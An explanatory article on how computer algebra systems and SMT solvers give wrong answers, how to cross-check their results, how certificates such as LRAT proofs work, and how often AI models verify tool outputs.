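Both 2 and −2 square to 4, but by convention √4 means the positive root, 2. With complex numbers, any such convention makes the root's value jump somewhere, along a line called a branch cut. Rules that hold for positive numbers can fail as a result. For instance, 1/√z equals √(1/z) for every positive z, but at z = −1 the first is 1/i = −i and the second is √−1 = i.

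Systems also differ in where they put their branch cuts. The angle whose cotangent is −1/2 is about 2.03 in Maple and −1.11 in Mathematica, as Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*. Both angles have the right cotangent, and the manuals usually document the choice, so neither system has a bug. But an AI that moves a formula from one system to the other may get a different answer without an error message.

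Sometimes a system states a condition and gets it wrong. Lichtblau discusses this integral:

∫₀^∞ e⁻ᵖᵗ sinh³(t) dt = 6/(p⁴ − 10p² + 9)

The integral of e⁻ᵖᵗ sinh³(t) from t = 0 to infinity is finite only if p is greater than 3, because sinh³(t) grows like e³ᵗ. Mathematica returned the right formula for the integral but with the condition that p is between 0 and 1. At p = 1/2 the formula gives about 0.91, although the integral is infinite. At p = 4 the formula correctly gives about 0.057, but Mathematica's condition excludes p = 4. The cause was a simple bug, which the developers fixed in the version they were working on.

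The usual way to evaluate an integral between two endpoints is to find an antiderivative and subtract its values there. This can fail if the antiderivative jumps or becomes infinite in between. Another of Lichtblau's examples is the integral of 1/x² from −1 to 1. Subtracting the values of the antiderivative −1/x at the endpoints gives −2. But 1/x² is always positive, and the area under it is infinite. Differentiating −1/x doesn't expose the error, because it correctly gives 1/x².

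Algebra systems look for such trouble spots before they subtract the antiderivative's values at the endpoints. Mathematica missed one in an integral from 0 to 2, and Lichtblau calls it "borderline hopeless" to find them in antiderivatives of this type. The developers had already changed the working version to return the integral unevaluated. After the change, Mathematica also returned the same integral from 0 to 1 unevaluated, although it had calculated that one correctly before.

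### Lost and spurious solutions

To solve √x = x − 2, a program can square both sides. This gives x² − 5x + 4 = 0, with the solutions 1 and 4. Substituting 4 into the original equation gives 2 = 2, but substituting 1 gives 1 = −1. Squaring created the extra solution because 1 and −1 have the same square.

Dividing both sides of x² = x by x loses the solution 0. Many numerical methods also miss solutions because they stop at the first one they find. The equation sin x = 1/2 has infinitely many solutions, but a search that starts near 0 will typically return only 0.52. Substituting the returned answers back into the equation can't reveal a missing solution, although it can expose an extra one.

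### Rounding inside an exact system

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ changes the 17th digit, so the result rounds back to 10¹⁶. Algebra systems can avoid this by using exact numbers, but a single decimal in the input can switch them to rounded ones.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that Mathematica gave different results for the same number written as a decimal and as a fraction. They subtracted one side of a known equation from the other, so the result should have been 0. Mathematica returned 0.398942 when they entered 1.5 for both variables, and "Indeterminate" when they entered 3/2.

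Mathematica's formula for the difference contains a fraction whose top and bottom both become infinite at 3/2. Very close to 3/2, the fraction is about −0.398942, which cancels the rest of the formula. With the exact input, Mathematica detected the undefined division of infinity by infinity. With the decimal, rounding apparently kept the top finite, so the fraction became a finite number divided by infinity, which is 0, and the rest of the formula was left uncancelled. Asking Mathematica for the limit at 3/2 gives the correct answer, 0.

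AI systems that write Python code can cause rounding without writing a decimal. Python turns 1/3 into a rounded number before SymPy receives it, so the code has to create an exact fraction in SymPy.

### No answer read as "no"

Even when a solver correctly returns "unknown", the program that called it may report a wrong answer. For example, a program that reports "no solution exists" for anything other than "sat" will do so even when the solver can't decide, runs out of time or crashes.

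Solvers can fail on questions that are easy for a person. Winterer describes a case in which cvc5 found that two numbers s and k can satisfy s × k = 1 but returned "unknown" for s × k ≥ 1, although any solution to the first problem also solves the second. Winterer's group looked for such cases by changing formulas that a solver could handle in ways that couldn't affect the correct answer. They reported 31 of these bugs in Z3 and cvc5.

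When an algebra system returns an integral unevaluated, a formula for it may still exist, so the result is like a solver's "unknown". A builder should keep all such results separate from a real "no" and report them to the user as "undecided".

### Testing Maple and Mathematica against a reference work

The Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF) is an online reference from NIST, the US standards agency. Greiner-Petter and colleagues compared its formulas with results from Maple and Mathematica to look for errors in both the library and the two systems.

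Their software extracted 6,623 equations and inequalities suitable for testing and translated as many as it could into each system's language. For each equation, the system first tried to simplify the difference between the two sides to zero. If that failed, the software substituted numbers, mostly from a set of ten real and complex values, and checked whether the two sides agreed to within 0.001.

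| | Maple | Mathematica |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 4,114 | 4,713 |
| Confirmed by simplification | 1,084 | 1,235 |
| Then tested with numbers | 2,618 | 3,474 |
| Confirmed with numbers | 698 | 784 |

In Mathematica, 1,784 of the numerical tests failed and another 655 ran out of time. Most of the failures came from how the library presents its formulas, rather than from errors in Mathematica. The library often gives the conditions for a formula in the surrounding text, where the software couldn't use them, and it doesn't list branch cuts next to each formula, so the software tested many formulas on numbers for which they don't hold.

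A wrong translation could also pass the test. One formula equates the second derivative of f with the derivative of its first derivative. The software treated f as a plain variable instead of a function, so both sides became 0 and matched.

The project found real errors in both Maple and Mathematica. Maple 2016 simplified a formula for repeated derivatives of e^(z²) erfc(z) to 0, where erfc is a standard function in statistics. With no derivatives taken, the expression is the function itself, which equals 1 at z = 0, so 0 can't be right. Maple's developers confirmed the defect. Mathematica correctly evaluated the difference between two expressions to 0 with the input 3/2 but crashed with 1.5. Its developers traced the fault to a 2016 version and fixed it in 2020.

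The reference work also had errors. Earlier work with the same software found a wrong sign in one formula, and the printed handbook had the same error. When a tool and a reference disagree, the mistake may be in either one or in the translation between them.

### An AI-assisted audit of SymPy

SymPy, the algebra system used in several of the experiments described earlier, is free and open source, so anyone can inspect its code. Ernest Ryu, a professor of applied mathematics at UCLA, and a group of students used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to search parts of it. Ryu announced the results to SymPy's developers on June 30 in *AI-assisted SymPy audit* (Ryu, 2026).

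The researchers were surprised to find "many relatively simple correctness issues" in SymPy. The agent discovered the errors, and the researchers then verified each one, compared them with SymPy's list of known problems and wrote a report. Ryu believed many of the errors were new.

The developers' replies were mixed. Jason Moore found the AI-assisted report an unusual way to submit bugs and asked the group to use the normal reporting system, which already had 4,690 open entries. After Ryu explained that people had written the report, Moore said the project accepts reports of bugs found by any means but expects people to do the communicating.

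Oscar Benjamin thought that many of the errors were probably known already, and that some would sound simple but be hard to fix. Benjamin also said that people were submitting more AI-written changes than the developers could read, and that most submissions from newcomers received no reply. AI has made it easier to find errors in SymPy, but someone still has to review each correction. Anyone building on SymPy can therefore expect some known errors to remain for a long time.

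### False "sat" and false "unsat"

A solver can wrongly report that a problem has a solution or wrongly report that it has none, and the first error is much easier to detect. Suppose a solver has to find a whole number of buses n with 48n ≥ 130 and n ≤ 2. No such number exists, but the solver returns "sat" (satisfiable) and offers n = 2. Multiplying 48 by 2 reveals the error, because 96 seats are fewer than the 130 required.

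Now suppose that the limit is three buses and the solver wrongly returns "unsat". That answer contains no number, so the user can't check it by multiplying. Anyone who already knows that three buses are enough can reject the answer, but people usually run a solver because they don't know a solution.

Winterer's group found a false "unsat" of this kind in cvc5 when the question was whether any number a satisfies tan(sin(sin a)) > a. The number −1 does, since the left side is then about −0.923. The researchers could recognize the error because they had this example. A user without one needs a proof from the solver or other independent evidence.

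A "sat" verdict can't always be tested either. Z3 once returned "sat" for the claim that every whole number is twice another whole number, which is false for 3. The claim has no unknowns for the solver to fill in, so the verdict came without values to test. In other cases, a solver correctly says that a solution exists but supplies values that don't work. Winterer calls this an invalid model, and testing the values reveals it.

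A false "unsat" is often more dangerous than a false "sat", and it is harder to detect. To show that a program is safe, a verifier typically uses a solver to search for an input that makes the program misbehave. If the solver returns "unsat", the verifier reports that no such input exists. A false "unsat" can therefore make a faulty program appear mathematically proven safe.

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes such a risk. TBTL develops a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Some of these programs protect digital money. The programs calculate in a finite field, where numbers return to 0 on reaching a large prime, in this case a 77-digit one.

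TBTL's team noticed that cvc5 was returning "unsat" for a formula that had a solution. They cut the formula down to a single equation:

2w₀ + w₁ = 4

The equation has many solutions, such as w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0. But cvc5 treated the left side as a two-digit binary number. If w₀ and w₁ can each be only 0 or 1, the left side is at most 2 + 1 = 3, so it can't equal 4. In general, an n-digit binary number is always less than 2ⁿ. This rule is correct, but the code applied it before checking that w₀ and w₁ were restricted to 0 and 1.

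The repair moved six lines of code so that this check came first. One of the developers who originally wrote that part of cvc5 approved the change, and it became part of the main code on February 27, 2026. The mistake resembles simplifying √(x²) to x, since both apply a valid rule without first checking its condition. In cvc5, the rule was deep inside the solver, where no user would see it.

### Hunting for solver bugs with generated formulas

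Researchers find many solver bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to provoke errors. The hard part is knowing the right answer to each generated formula.

One of Winterer's methods builds formulas whose answer follows from their construction. It takes two formulas that have solutions, for example "x > 0 and x > 1" and "y < 0 and y < 1". It then introduces z = x + y and replaces some of the x's with z − y and some of the y's with z − x:

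x > 0, z − y > 1, z − x < 0, y < 1

The combined formula must have a solution too. Taking x = 2 and y = −1 gives z = 1, and all four conditions hold. A solver that returns "unsat" for this formula has a soundness bug.

A simpler method changes one operator in an existing formula, such as "differs from" to "equals", and gives the new formula to two solvers. If one returns "sat" and the other "unsat", at least one is wrong. This method led to 1,254 bug reports, including one for the false claim about even numbers.

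From July 2019 to July 2024, the group reported 1,825 bugs in Z3 and in cvc5 and its predecessor CVC4:

| | Z3 | CVC4 and cvc5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | 1,273 | 552 | 1,825 |
| Bugs fixed | 928 | 405 | 1,333 |
| Soundness bugs reported | 395 | 88 | 483 |
| Soundness bugs fixed | 275 | 74 | 349 |

Of the 483 soundness bugs, 286 affected the solvers' default modes, so a user could encounter them without choosing unusual options. The non-soundness bugs were mostly crashes, invalid models and performance problems.

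New bugs keep appearing because developers keep changing the solvers. CAST, a service introduced in 2026, runs fuzzing tests automatically as the code changes. In 90 days it found 42 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, 12 of them soundness issues. The developers confirmed and fixed 33 of the 42 and dismissed none as invalid.

### What bug counts say about ordinary questions

Winterer's 483 soundness bugs show that a bare "unsat" from a leading solver isn't proof. They don't give an error rate, because a bug count leaves out the questions the solver answered correctly.

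*Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) reports tests that ran about ten million formulas through Z3 and cvc5, and 727 of them, about one in 14,000, triggered a bug. Many formulas triggered the same bug, so there were 45 reported bugs in total. Of these, 35 were crashes, 6 were invalid models and only 4 were soundness bugs.

The rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower, because Sun and colleagues deliberately tested formulas that were likely to fail. They built them from older formulas that had already caused trouble and combined features that people rarely use together.

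But the error rate can be much higher for a particular application. If a solver bug affects one question in a million overall, and those questions all come from the same type of program, that program's users may see wrong answers every day while everyone else sees none. TBTL's equation was only one line long, so other programs that used this part of cvc5 could easily have produced something similar, though a solver used to plan school buses would never have run the faulty code.

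Bug counts are also a poor way to compare tools. Z3 has more than four times as many soundness bugs in Winterer's table as CVC4 and cvc5 together, but the count depends partly on how heavily the researchers tested each solver and which features they chose to test. Developers have fixed most of the bugs in the table, so a tool with a long list may be well tested, while one with no reported bugs may never have been tested.

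The 4,690 open entries for SymPy are not all wrong answers, because the word "bug" also covers other problems. The titles in SymPy's *Issues* from 2024 include both a derivative that SymPy wrongly sets to 0 and a problem with displaying arrows over letters. In the 2026 online discussion *Potentially useful for finding bugs*, a developer of the algebra system FriCAS explains that many of its apparent bugs are missing features.

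Running the same tests on different versions of a solver is more informative. Winterer generated eight million small formulas and ran them on 61 releases of Z3, CVC4 and cvc5 spanning six years. The number of formulas that triggered bugs fell over time in both Z3 and the CVC solvers. Text strings were once among the least reliable areas, but string formulas triggered no bugs in recent releases. This is good evidence that the solvers have improved on small formulas, though larger ones may still expose other bugs.

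The most direct way to estimate a tool's error rate in one application is to test it on a random sample of that application's questions with known answers. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting N independent questions all right is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5% when p is 3/N. So if a tool answers 3,000 such questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 0.1%. The test has to be repeated if the questions change or the tool is updated.

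## Cross-checking a result that comes without a proof

Algebra systems usually return an answer without a proof, and solvers often do too unless the user asks for a certificate. A user can still test such an answer. The table lists five checks in the order it makes sense to try them, though few results allow all five.

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tool on a solved problem | Recompute a published value | Bugs that affect only the new problem |
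| Substitute the answer back | Put 4 into √x = x − 2 | Other solutions |
| Evaluate both sides at random points | Compare a product with its expansion | An error that is zero at those points |
| Recompute modulo a prime | Compare remainders on division by 7 | An error that is a multiple of the prime |
| Use a second system | Repeat a Mathematica calculation in Maple | Errors that both systems share |

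### Starting with a solved problem

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes two months of work with Anthropic's model Claude on problems posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and collaborators. Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, whose mathematical training was one university calculus course, ran the computations and decided how to check them. Claude's mistakes usually looked as convincing as its correct work, so Padhi adopted strict rules, most of them after errors they would have prevented.

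One rule was to test every new tool on a problem with a known answer and require exact agreement. This exposed a routine in an algebra library that failed on the examples in the library's own documentation. Without the test, Padhi would have attributed the failure to the mathematics.

A solved problem used as a check should be as large as the real one. In one case, a wrong limit in Claude's code corrupted a sequence of numbers only from about the 104th term, so comparing the early terms did not reveal the error.

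Padhi also ran tests that were supposed to fail. For a counting formula with two parts, the code evaluated the full formula and a version with one part left out. The full formula matched the known counts, and the shortened one was wrong in exactly the cases where the missing part should matter. If both had matched, the test would have given no evidence about that part.

A search that finds nothing needs a similar test. One of Padhi's programs reported "no solution" at every size because a rounding fault had filled its table of equations with noise. Padhi therefore made the solvers report how many candidates they had found before comparing them with the data. If there were none, the search was probably too narrow. If there were some but none fitted the data, the problem was probably set up wrongly.

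### Substitution and a rough estimate

The easiest way to check a solution to an equation is to substitute it back in, but this can't reveal missing solutions. If a tool solves x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and returns only 8, its answer passes the check even though 3 is also a solution.

The value of a definite integral can't be substituted into anything, but a rough estimate of its size may be enough to reject it. The algebra system Maxima has returned −17π, about −53.4, for

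∫₀^π sin(2t) sin(t) / (cos(t) + 3) dt.

The numerator of this fraction stays between −1 and 1, and the denominator is at least 2. The integral runs over an interval of length π, so it must lie between −π/2 and π/2, or about −1.6 and 1.6. The correct value is (12√2 − 17)π, about −0.09. Maxima had lost the term with the square root.

### Random points and exact arithmetic

Suppose a tool claims that two polynomials of degree at most 20 are equal, and the claim is false. Their difference is then a polynomial of degree at most 20 that isn't zero everywhere, so it has at most 20 roots. The test picks x at random from a million different values and calculates both sides exactly. It misses the error only if x happens to be a root, and the chance of that is at most

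20 / 1,000,000 = 2 in 100,000.

If the test picks a second point independently, the chance that both points miss the error is at most (2/100,000)², or 4 in 10 billion. The same limits hold for polynomials in several variables if the test picks a value for each variable independently. The degree is then the largest sum of exponents in any term.

The guarantee depends on choosing the points at random. The polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 20) is zero at every whole number from 1 to 20, so someone who tried only those values would conclude that it is always zero.

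It also depends on the formulas being polynomials. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so testing it at a million whole numbers would not distinguish it from 0. Greiner-Petter and colleagues found a real error that a test at a single badly chosen point would miss. With one option switched off, Mathematica evaluated the integral of e⁻ᵗ/t from z to infinity as the correct function plus ln z. The added term is 0 at z = 1, so the result looks right there, but at z = 2 it is too large by about 0.69.

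### Why a tolerance weakens the test

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds, so a test that uses it has to accept two values as equal when they are only close, and the guarantee no longer holds, even for polynomials.

The claim that x²⁰ = 0 for every x is false, and an exact test can miss the error only at x = 0. A test that accepts any difference below 0.001 misses it at every point between about −0.71 and 0.71, because 0.7²⁰ is only about 0.0008. If the test picks points at random between −1 and 1, each has about a 71% chance of missing the error. A smaller tolerance would help, but rounding errors would then make the test reject more true identities.

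Some software keeps track of rounding error. FLINT, a widely used library for exact and high-precision arithmetic, can return a number with a guaranteed limit on its error. If the two sides of a claimed equation differ by 0.0008, with an error of at most 0.0001, the claim is certainly false. If the possible range of the difference includes 0, the test is undecided at that point.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues, who used the same tolerance in their numerical tests of Maple and Mathematica, write that testing a small number of values can never give enough confidence to verify a formula. They also chose their values to avoid places where functions jump or become infinite, which is where algebra systems tend to disagree.

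A failed test doesn't prove an error either. The researchers ran their numerical test on 1,235 equations that Mathematica had already confirmed by algebra, and 94 failed. Nearly all the failures came from test values for which the formula was undefined or didn't hold. Two came from a bug in Mathematica.

### Recomputing modulo a prime

Working modulo 7 means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. We can use this to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Both 83 and 97 leave a remainder of 6, so their product must leave the same remainder as 6 × 6 = 36, which is 1, and 8,051 does leave 1. The wrong answer 8,041 leaves 5, so it fails the check. But 8,058 would pass, because it is wrong by exactly 7.

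A large random prime is unlikely to divide the error in a wrong determinant and so miss it. Mathematica's wrong determinant differed from the true one by a number with 9,769 digits. At most 1,085 primes above a billion can divide a number of that size, since the product of any more would be too large. About 47 million primes lie between one and two billion, so the chance that one picked at random from that range would miss the error is at most about 2 in 100,000. The check is also fast, because a program can reduce every intermediate result to a remainder of at most ten digits.

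Padhi used remainders both to compute an answer and to check it. The answer to one challenge was a single number with 8,367 digits. The program computed the remainder when this number is divided by each of more than a thousand primes, then combined the remainders into the full number. It then computed remainders for new primes and compared them with those of the full number. A faulty remainder, or too few primes, would almost certainly have caused a mismatch.

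A wrong formula would still have passed that check, because the new remainders came from the same formula. To test the formula, Padhi used it to recompute the published answer to a smaller version of the problem, and every digit matched. This took less than three minutes, compared with 35.9 hours for the original calculation.

### When a second system isn't a second opinion

Mathematica's determinant error came to light because Maple gave a different value. Agreement between systems is harder to interpret, because they may share code. SageMath, Singular, Macaulay2, Maple and Mathematica all rely on the FLINT library, according to its website. They don't use it for every calculation, but if two of them pass the same task to FLINT, a bug there can give both the same wrong answer.

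SageMath also passes some tasks to other complete algebra systems. SageMath's *Symbolic Integration* lists Maxima, Giac and SymPy as the default programs for integrals, so a user who compares SageMath's answer with SymPy's may be comparing SymPy with itself. The user can avoid this by telling SageMath which program to use. For the integral that Maxima got wrong, SymPy, Giac and FriCAS all gave the correct value.

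Even programs with no common code can fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without contact with each other. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than if the failures had been independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such overlaps to shared readings of an ambiguous specification and to similar designs and reasoning. Two programs written by the same language model are likely to have these in common too.

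A shared formalization is worse still, because any error in it will lead even two perfect systems to the same wrong answer. If the formalization of the school trip leaves out the teachers, every calculator will give the same wrong total.

It is safer to change the method as well as the program. Padhi estimated a mathematical constant by extending a sequence toward its limit and got 0.5212860373. The estimates were still rising slowly, though they seemed to have settled, and the value was wrong from the eighth digit. For the final value, 0.52128605909, Padhi used far more terms and checked the result against a method based on different assumptions.

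### Do models check their tools?

An AI system can run most of these checks itself, but it has no obvious reason to start one if a tool returns a wrong result without an error message. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) tested this situation by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus and number theory, along with tools for the calculations. In half the trials, a hidden program was set to replace one tool result with a wrong one. All other calls returned the true result.

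The researchers compared four designs:

- **No check:** the model solved the problem and submitted an answer.
- **Required reconsideration:** after the model submitted an answer, a message told it to check its reasoning and tool use and submit again.
- **Optional reviewer:** the model could ask a fresh copy of itself to review a tool result.
- **Optional verifier:** the model could call a program that tested the result by a different method, such as substitution.

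With no check and no corruption, both models got every graded answer right. The table shows their accuracy when they received a corrupted result.

| Design | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| Required reconsideration | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Optional reviewer | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
| Optional verifier | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

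The optional checks helped little because the models seldom used them. They called the reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the verifier in 19 of 55, and 25 of those 26 trials ended with the right answer. The models sometimes checked a result in other ways, for example by recalculating it by hand. Across all 109 trials, they were right in 76 of the 78 where they made any kind of check and in 12 of the 31 where they made none. This doesn't prove that the checks made the difference, since a model may check mainly when a result already looks odd.

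In one trial, Sonnet had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. The tool returned 0 instead of 1. When the reviewer was optional, Sonnet correctly wrote that the sum was 7,240 but accepted 0 as the remainder without calling the reviewer. When it was required to reconsider, it first submitted 0, then worked out that 19 × 381 = 7,239 and corrected its answer to 1.

The perfect scores warrant caution. Each figure in the table rests on fewer than 30 trials, and Sonnet's improvement from 22 of 27 to 27 of 27 could be chance. The problems were easy enough for the models to solve without a tool, so they could recognize a wrong result in a way they couldn't if the problem required a tool. In 11 of the 55 trials that required the model to reconsider, it repeated the same call and received the true value. Every design also included an instruction to use tools instead of calculating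 by hand, which may have discouraged the model from checking.

Repeating the call won't help with most real bugs, because the same code usually makes the same mistake again. Mathematica's determinant function was an exception, since it gave a different wrong value each time. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) shows the effect of a repeated error in a test with 24 questions about public data tables. The agent first received corrupted data, then tried each question twice more. It was never right when the tool still returned corrupted data. When the tool returned correct data, the agent was right 48 times out of 48 if it started afresh and 47 times if it reviewed its earlier work.

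Telling a model in advance to check its tools' results may not be enough. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The models treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Kraishan tried adding an instruction to check each result for two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, and it made no difference.

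Requiring the model to reconsider may have worked better because the request came in a separate message after the model had answered, though the tasks also differed. A builder can have the surrounding software run the check, so that it happens whether or not the model initiates it.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, describe software that checks a model's algebra while the model is still reasoning. The researchers, who also created the ASyMOB benchmark, left the model no say in when to check:

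1. The software scans the model's text for completed equations. It skips definitions and most equations that state a condition to solve, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0.
2. SymPy calculates both sides of each remaining equation, using sample values for any variables, and compares them within a tolerance.
3. The verdict is "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout". Only "fails" interrupts the model.
4. After a failure, the software deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step. It adds a short note that the two sides differ, and the model continues from there. It does this at most three times per problem.

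Three open-weight models each attempted 2,700 of ASyMOB's easier problems five times, with and without the checks. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models wrote only 6–7% more text. In the early TPBench experiment, telling models to verify every step themselves had mostly disrupted their work, whereas these checks interrupt the model only when one fails.

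Accuracy rose by 6–10 percentage points on answers in which the software found an error and hardly changed on the rest. Many errors never appeared as an equation that SymPy could test. Depending on the model, the software found a faulty equation in 22–72% of the answers that were wrong without checks. The model then reached the right answer in 21–51% of those cases.

"Holds" means only that the two sides agreed at the sampled values, so it has the same weakness as any test with a tolerance. The software also checks each equation separately, so it would accept 130/48 = 65/24 even if the model had left out the teachers, and it might reject √(x²) = x in a problem where x is known to be positive.

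### Reading a calculation without rerunning it

In longer projects, one AI agent may run a calculation and another may decide whether to accept it. *ALBILICH* (Gong, Zeng and Yang, 2026) describes such a system for mathematical research. Its researcher agents can use SageMath, GAP, Macaulay2 and Singular, but they can't approve their own claims. For each calculation, the system saves a transcript containing the question, the cases covered, the code, the output and the software version. A separate verifier agent reads this transcript and decides whether the result supports the claim.

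The verifier doesn't rerun the code. It can catch code that answers the wrong question or a conclusion the researcher drew too broadly. But if correct code produced a wrong output, the transcript may look normal. A transcript of Mathematica's determinant calculation would have shown a sensible command followed by a number with thousands of digits. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a claim based on a calculation "carries the trust level of its transcript". Since the system keeps the code and inputs, a builder could add a step that repeats important calculations, preferably in a different system.

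If Albilich's researcher agent uses a calculation to support a claim about infinitely many cases, it must also give an argument that the calculation covers them all. In Padhi's work, several patterns that held for five values in a row turned out to be false.

One open problem in group theory was whether any group of a certain kind has a property that concerns all the ways the group can act on a set. Albilich showed that one does by giving an example with 168 elements. Its proof reduces the infinitely many possible actions to a finite list, and GAP then checks the list. Human experts verified the result. Rerunning GAP would test only the calculation, so someone still had to check the argument that the list was complete.

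## Asking for a certificate with the answer

Some tools return an answer with a certificate, which is extra output that lets a separate program, the checker, confirm that the answer is correct for the given input. Without a certificate, the user has to devise a test. Certificates are most useful for answers such as "unsat" or "no better timetable exists", because these contain no values to substitute back into the problem.

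### What the checker guarantees

LEDA, a library of algorithms, reported that a certain network could not be drawn without lines crossing. In 1993, a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a drawing of that network with no crossings. They needed several days to find the bug. Mehlhorn and Näher then adopted the rule that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check, as McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues recount in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010).

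An ordinary program turns an input x into an output y. A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate w, and the checker reads x, y and w together. The method rests on one statement, the witness property:

If the checker accepts (x, y, w), then y is a correct output for x.

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no feuding pair shares a table, and gives a program the list of feuds. If the program answers "possible", the certificate is a seating plan, and the checker confirms that no pair on the list sits together. If the program answers "impossible", the certificate is a ring of feuds with an odd number of guests, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Carl, and Carl with Ann. Neighbours in the ring have to sit at different tables, so the seating would have to alternate between the two tables all the way around, which is impossible with an odd number of guests. The checker only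 needs to confirm that the number is odd and that every feud in the ring is on the list.

The witness property holds for every possible w, so it doesn't matter whether w came from a correct program, a faulty one, a language model or a lucky guess. A bug can prevent a program from producing a valid certificate, but it can't make the program produce one for a wrong answer, because none exists. The user therefore has to trust only the checker and the argument behind the witness property.

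McConnell and colleagues also informally require that the check be easy to carry out and that the witness property have a short proof the user can follow. The user doesn't need to know why a certificate always exists. For example, a theorem guarantees an odd ring in every impossible seating problem, but a host who is looking at such a ring doesn't need the theorem to see that the seating is impossible.

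If the checker rejects the certificate, either the answer or the certificate is faulty, and the user should rely on neither. Each run therefore also tests the program on the user's own question rather than on an example with a known answer.

### Three certificates worked by hand

**A greatest common divisor.** The largest number that divides both 252 and 198 is 18. The certificate consists of the multipliers 4 and −5, and the checker confirms two facts:

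- 18 divides both numbers, since 252 = 14 · 18 and 198 = 11 · 18.
- 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

The divisions show that 18 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 · 252 − 5 · 198, which is 18.

If a program wrongly returned 6 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the division check would pass, because 6 divides both numbers. But the program could not supply integer multipliers that combine 252 and 198 to give 6, because every such combination is a multiple of 18. If it returned 36, it could supply multipliers, since 8 · 252 − 10 · 198 = 36, but the division check would fail because 36 doesn't divide 198.

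The multipliers take almost no work to find. Euclid's method repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. For 252 and 198, the steps are 252 = 198 + 54, then 198 = 3 · 54 + 36, then 54 = 36 + 18. Working backwards gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 · 54 − 198 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198.

**An impossible set of constraints.** No numbers satisfy x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1. To prove this, write the last two as −x ≥ −1 and −y ≥ −1 and add all three:

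(x + y) − x − y ≥ 3 − 1 − 1, so 0 ≥ 1.

Any x and y that met the constraints would also satisfy this sum. No values satisfy it, so the constraints have no solution. The certificate is the list of multipliers, here 1, 1 and 1. The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

The proof that two buses aren't enough for the school trip uses a larger multiplier. Multiplying −n ≥ −2 by 48 and adding 48n ≥ 130 gives 0 ≥ 34, which is false. The 34 is the number of pupils without a seat. A theorem called Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for every impossible list of linear constraints when the variables can be any real numbers.

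**An impossible set of clauses.** A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Let a mean "Ann comes" and b mean "Ben comes":

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each clause rules out one of the four possible guest lists, so no list is left. A solver can prove this in two steps, each using unit propagation, the rule that if all but one of a clause's alternatives are false, the remaining one must be true.

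If Ann doesn't come, clause 1 forces Ben to come, and clause 2 fails. Ann must therefore come, so the new clause "a" becomes clause 5. With Ann coming, clause 3 forces Ben to come too, and clause 4 fails. The solver records this contradiction as the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never be true.

Listing the cases would be just as quick for a problem with four clauses. But 300 variables give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe, while a proof by clauses may still be short.

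### Logs from SAT solvers

Solvers write such proofs as logs. The DRAT format, from 2014, lists the derived clauses in order, and the checker has to search for the earlier clauses that justify each one. LRAT, from 2017, adds this information. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses the same four clauses to explain it. In that format, the whole proof takes two lines, shown here in words:

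- Clause 5 is "a". Use clauses 1 and 2.
- Clause 6 is empty. Use clauses 5, 3 and 4.

An LRAT checker follows the hints in the proof and never searches, which keeps it small and fast. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking the LRAT logs of CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, is now faster than solving.

The logs can also contain steps that don't follow from the earlier clauses but can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. If Ann and Ben are interchangeable in a timetable problem, for example, a solver may require Ann to take the earlier shift. Since every step preserves solvability, a log that ends in the empty clause, which has no solution, shows that the original problem had none either.

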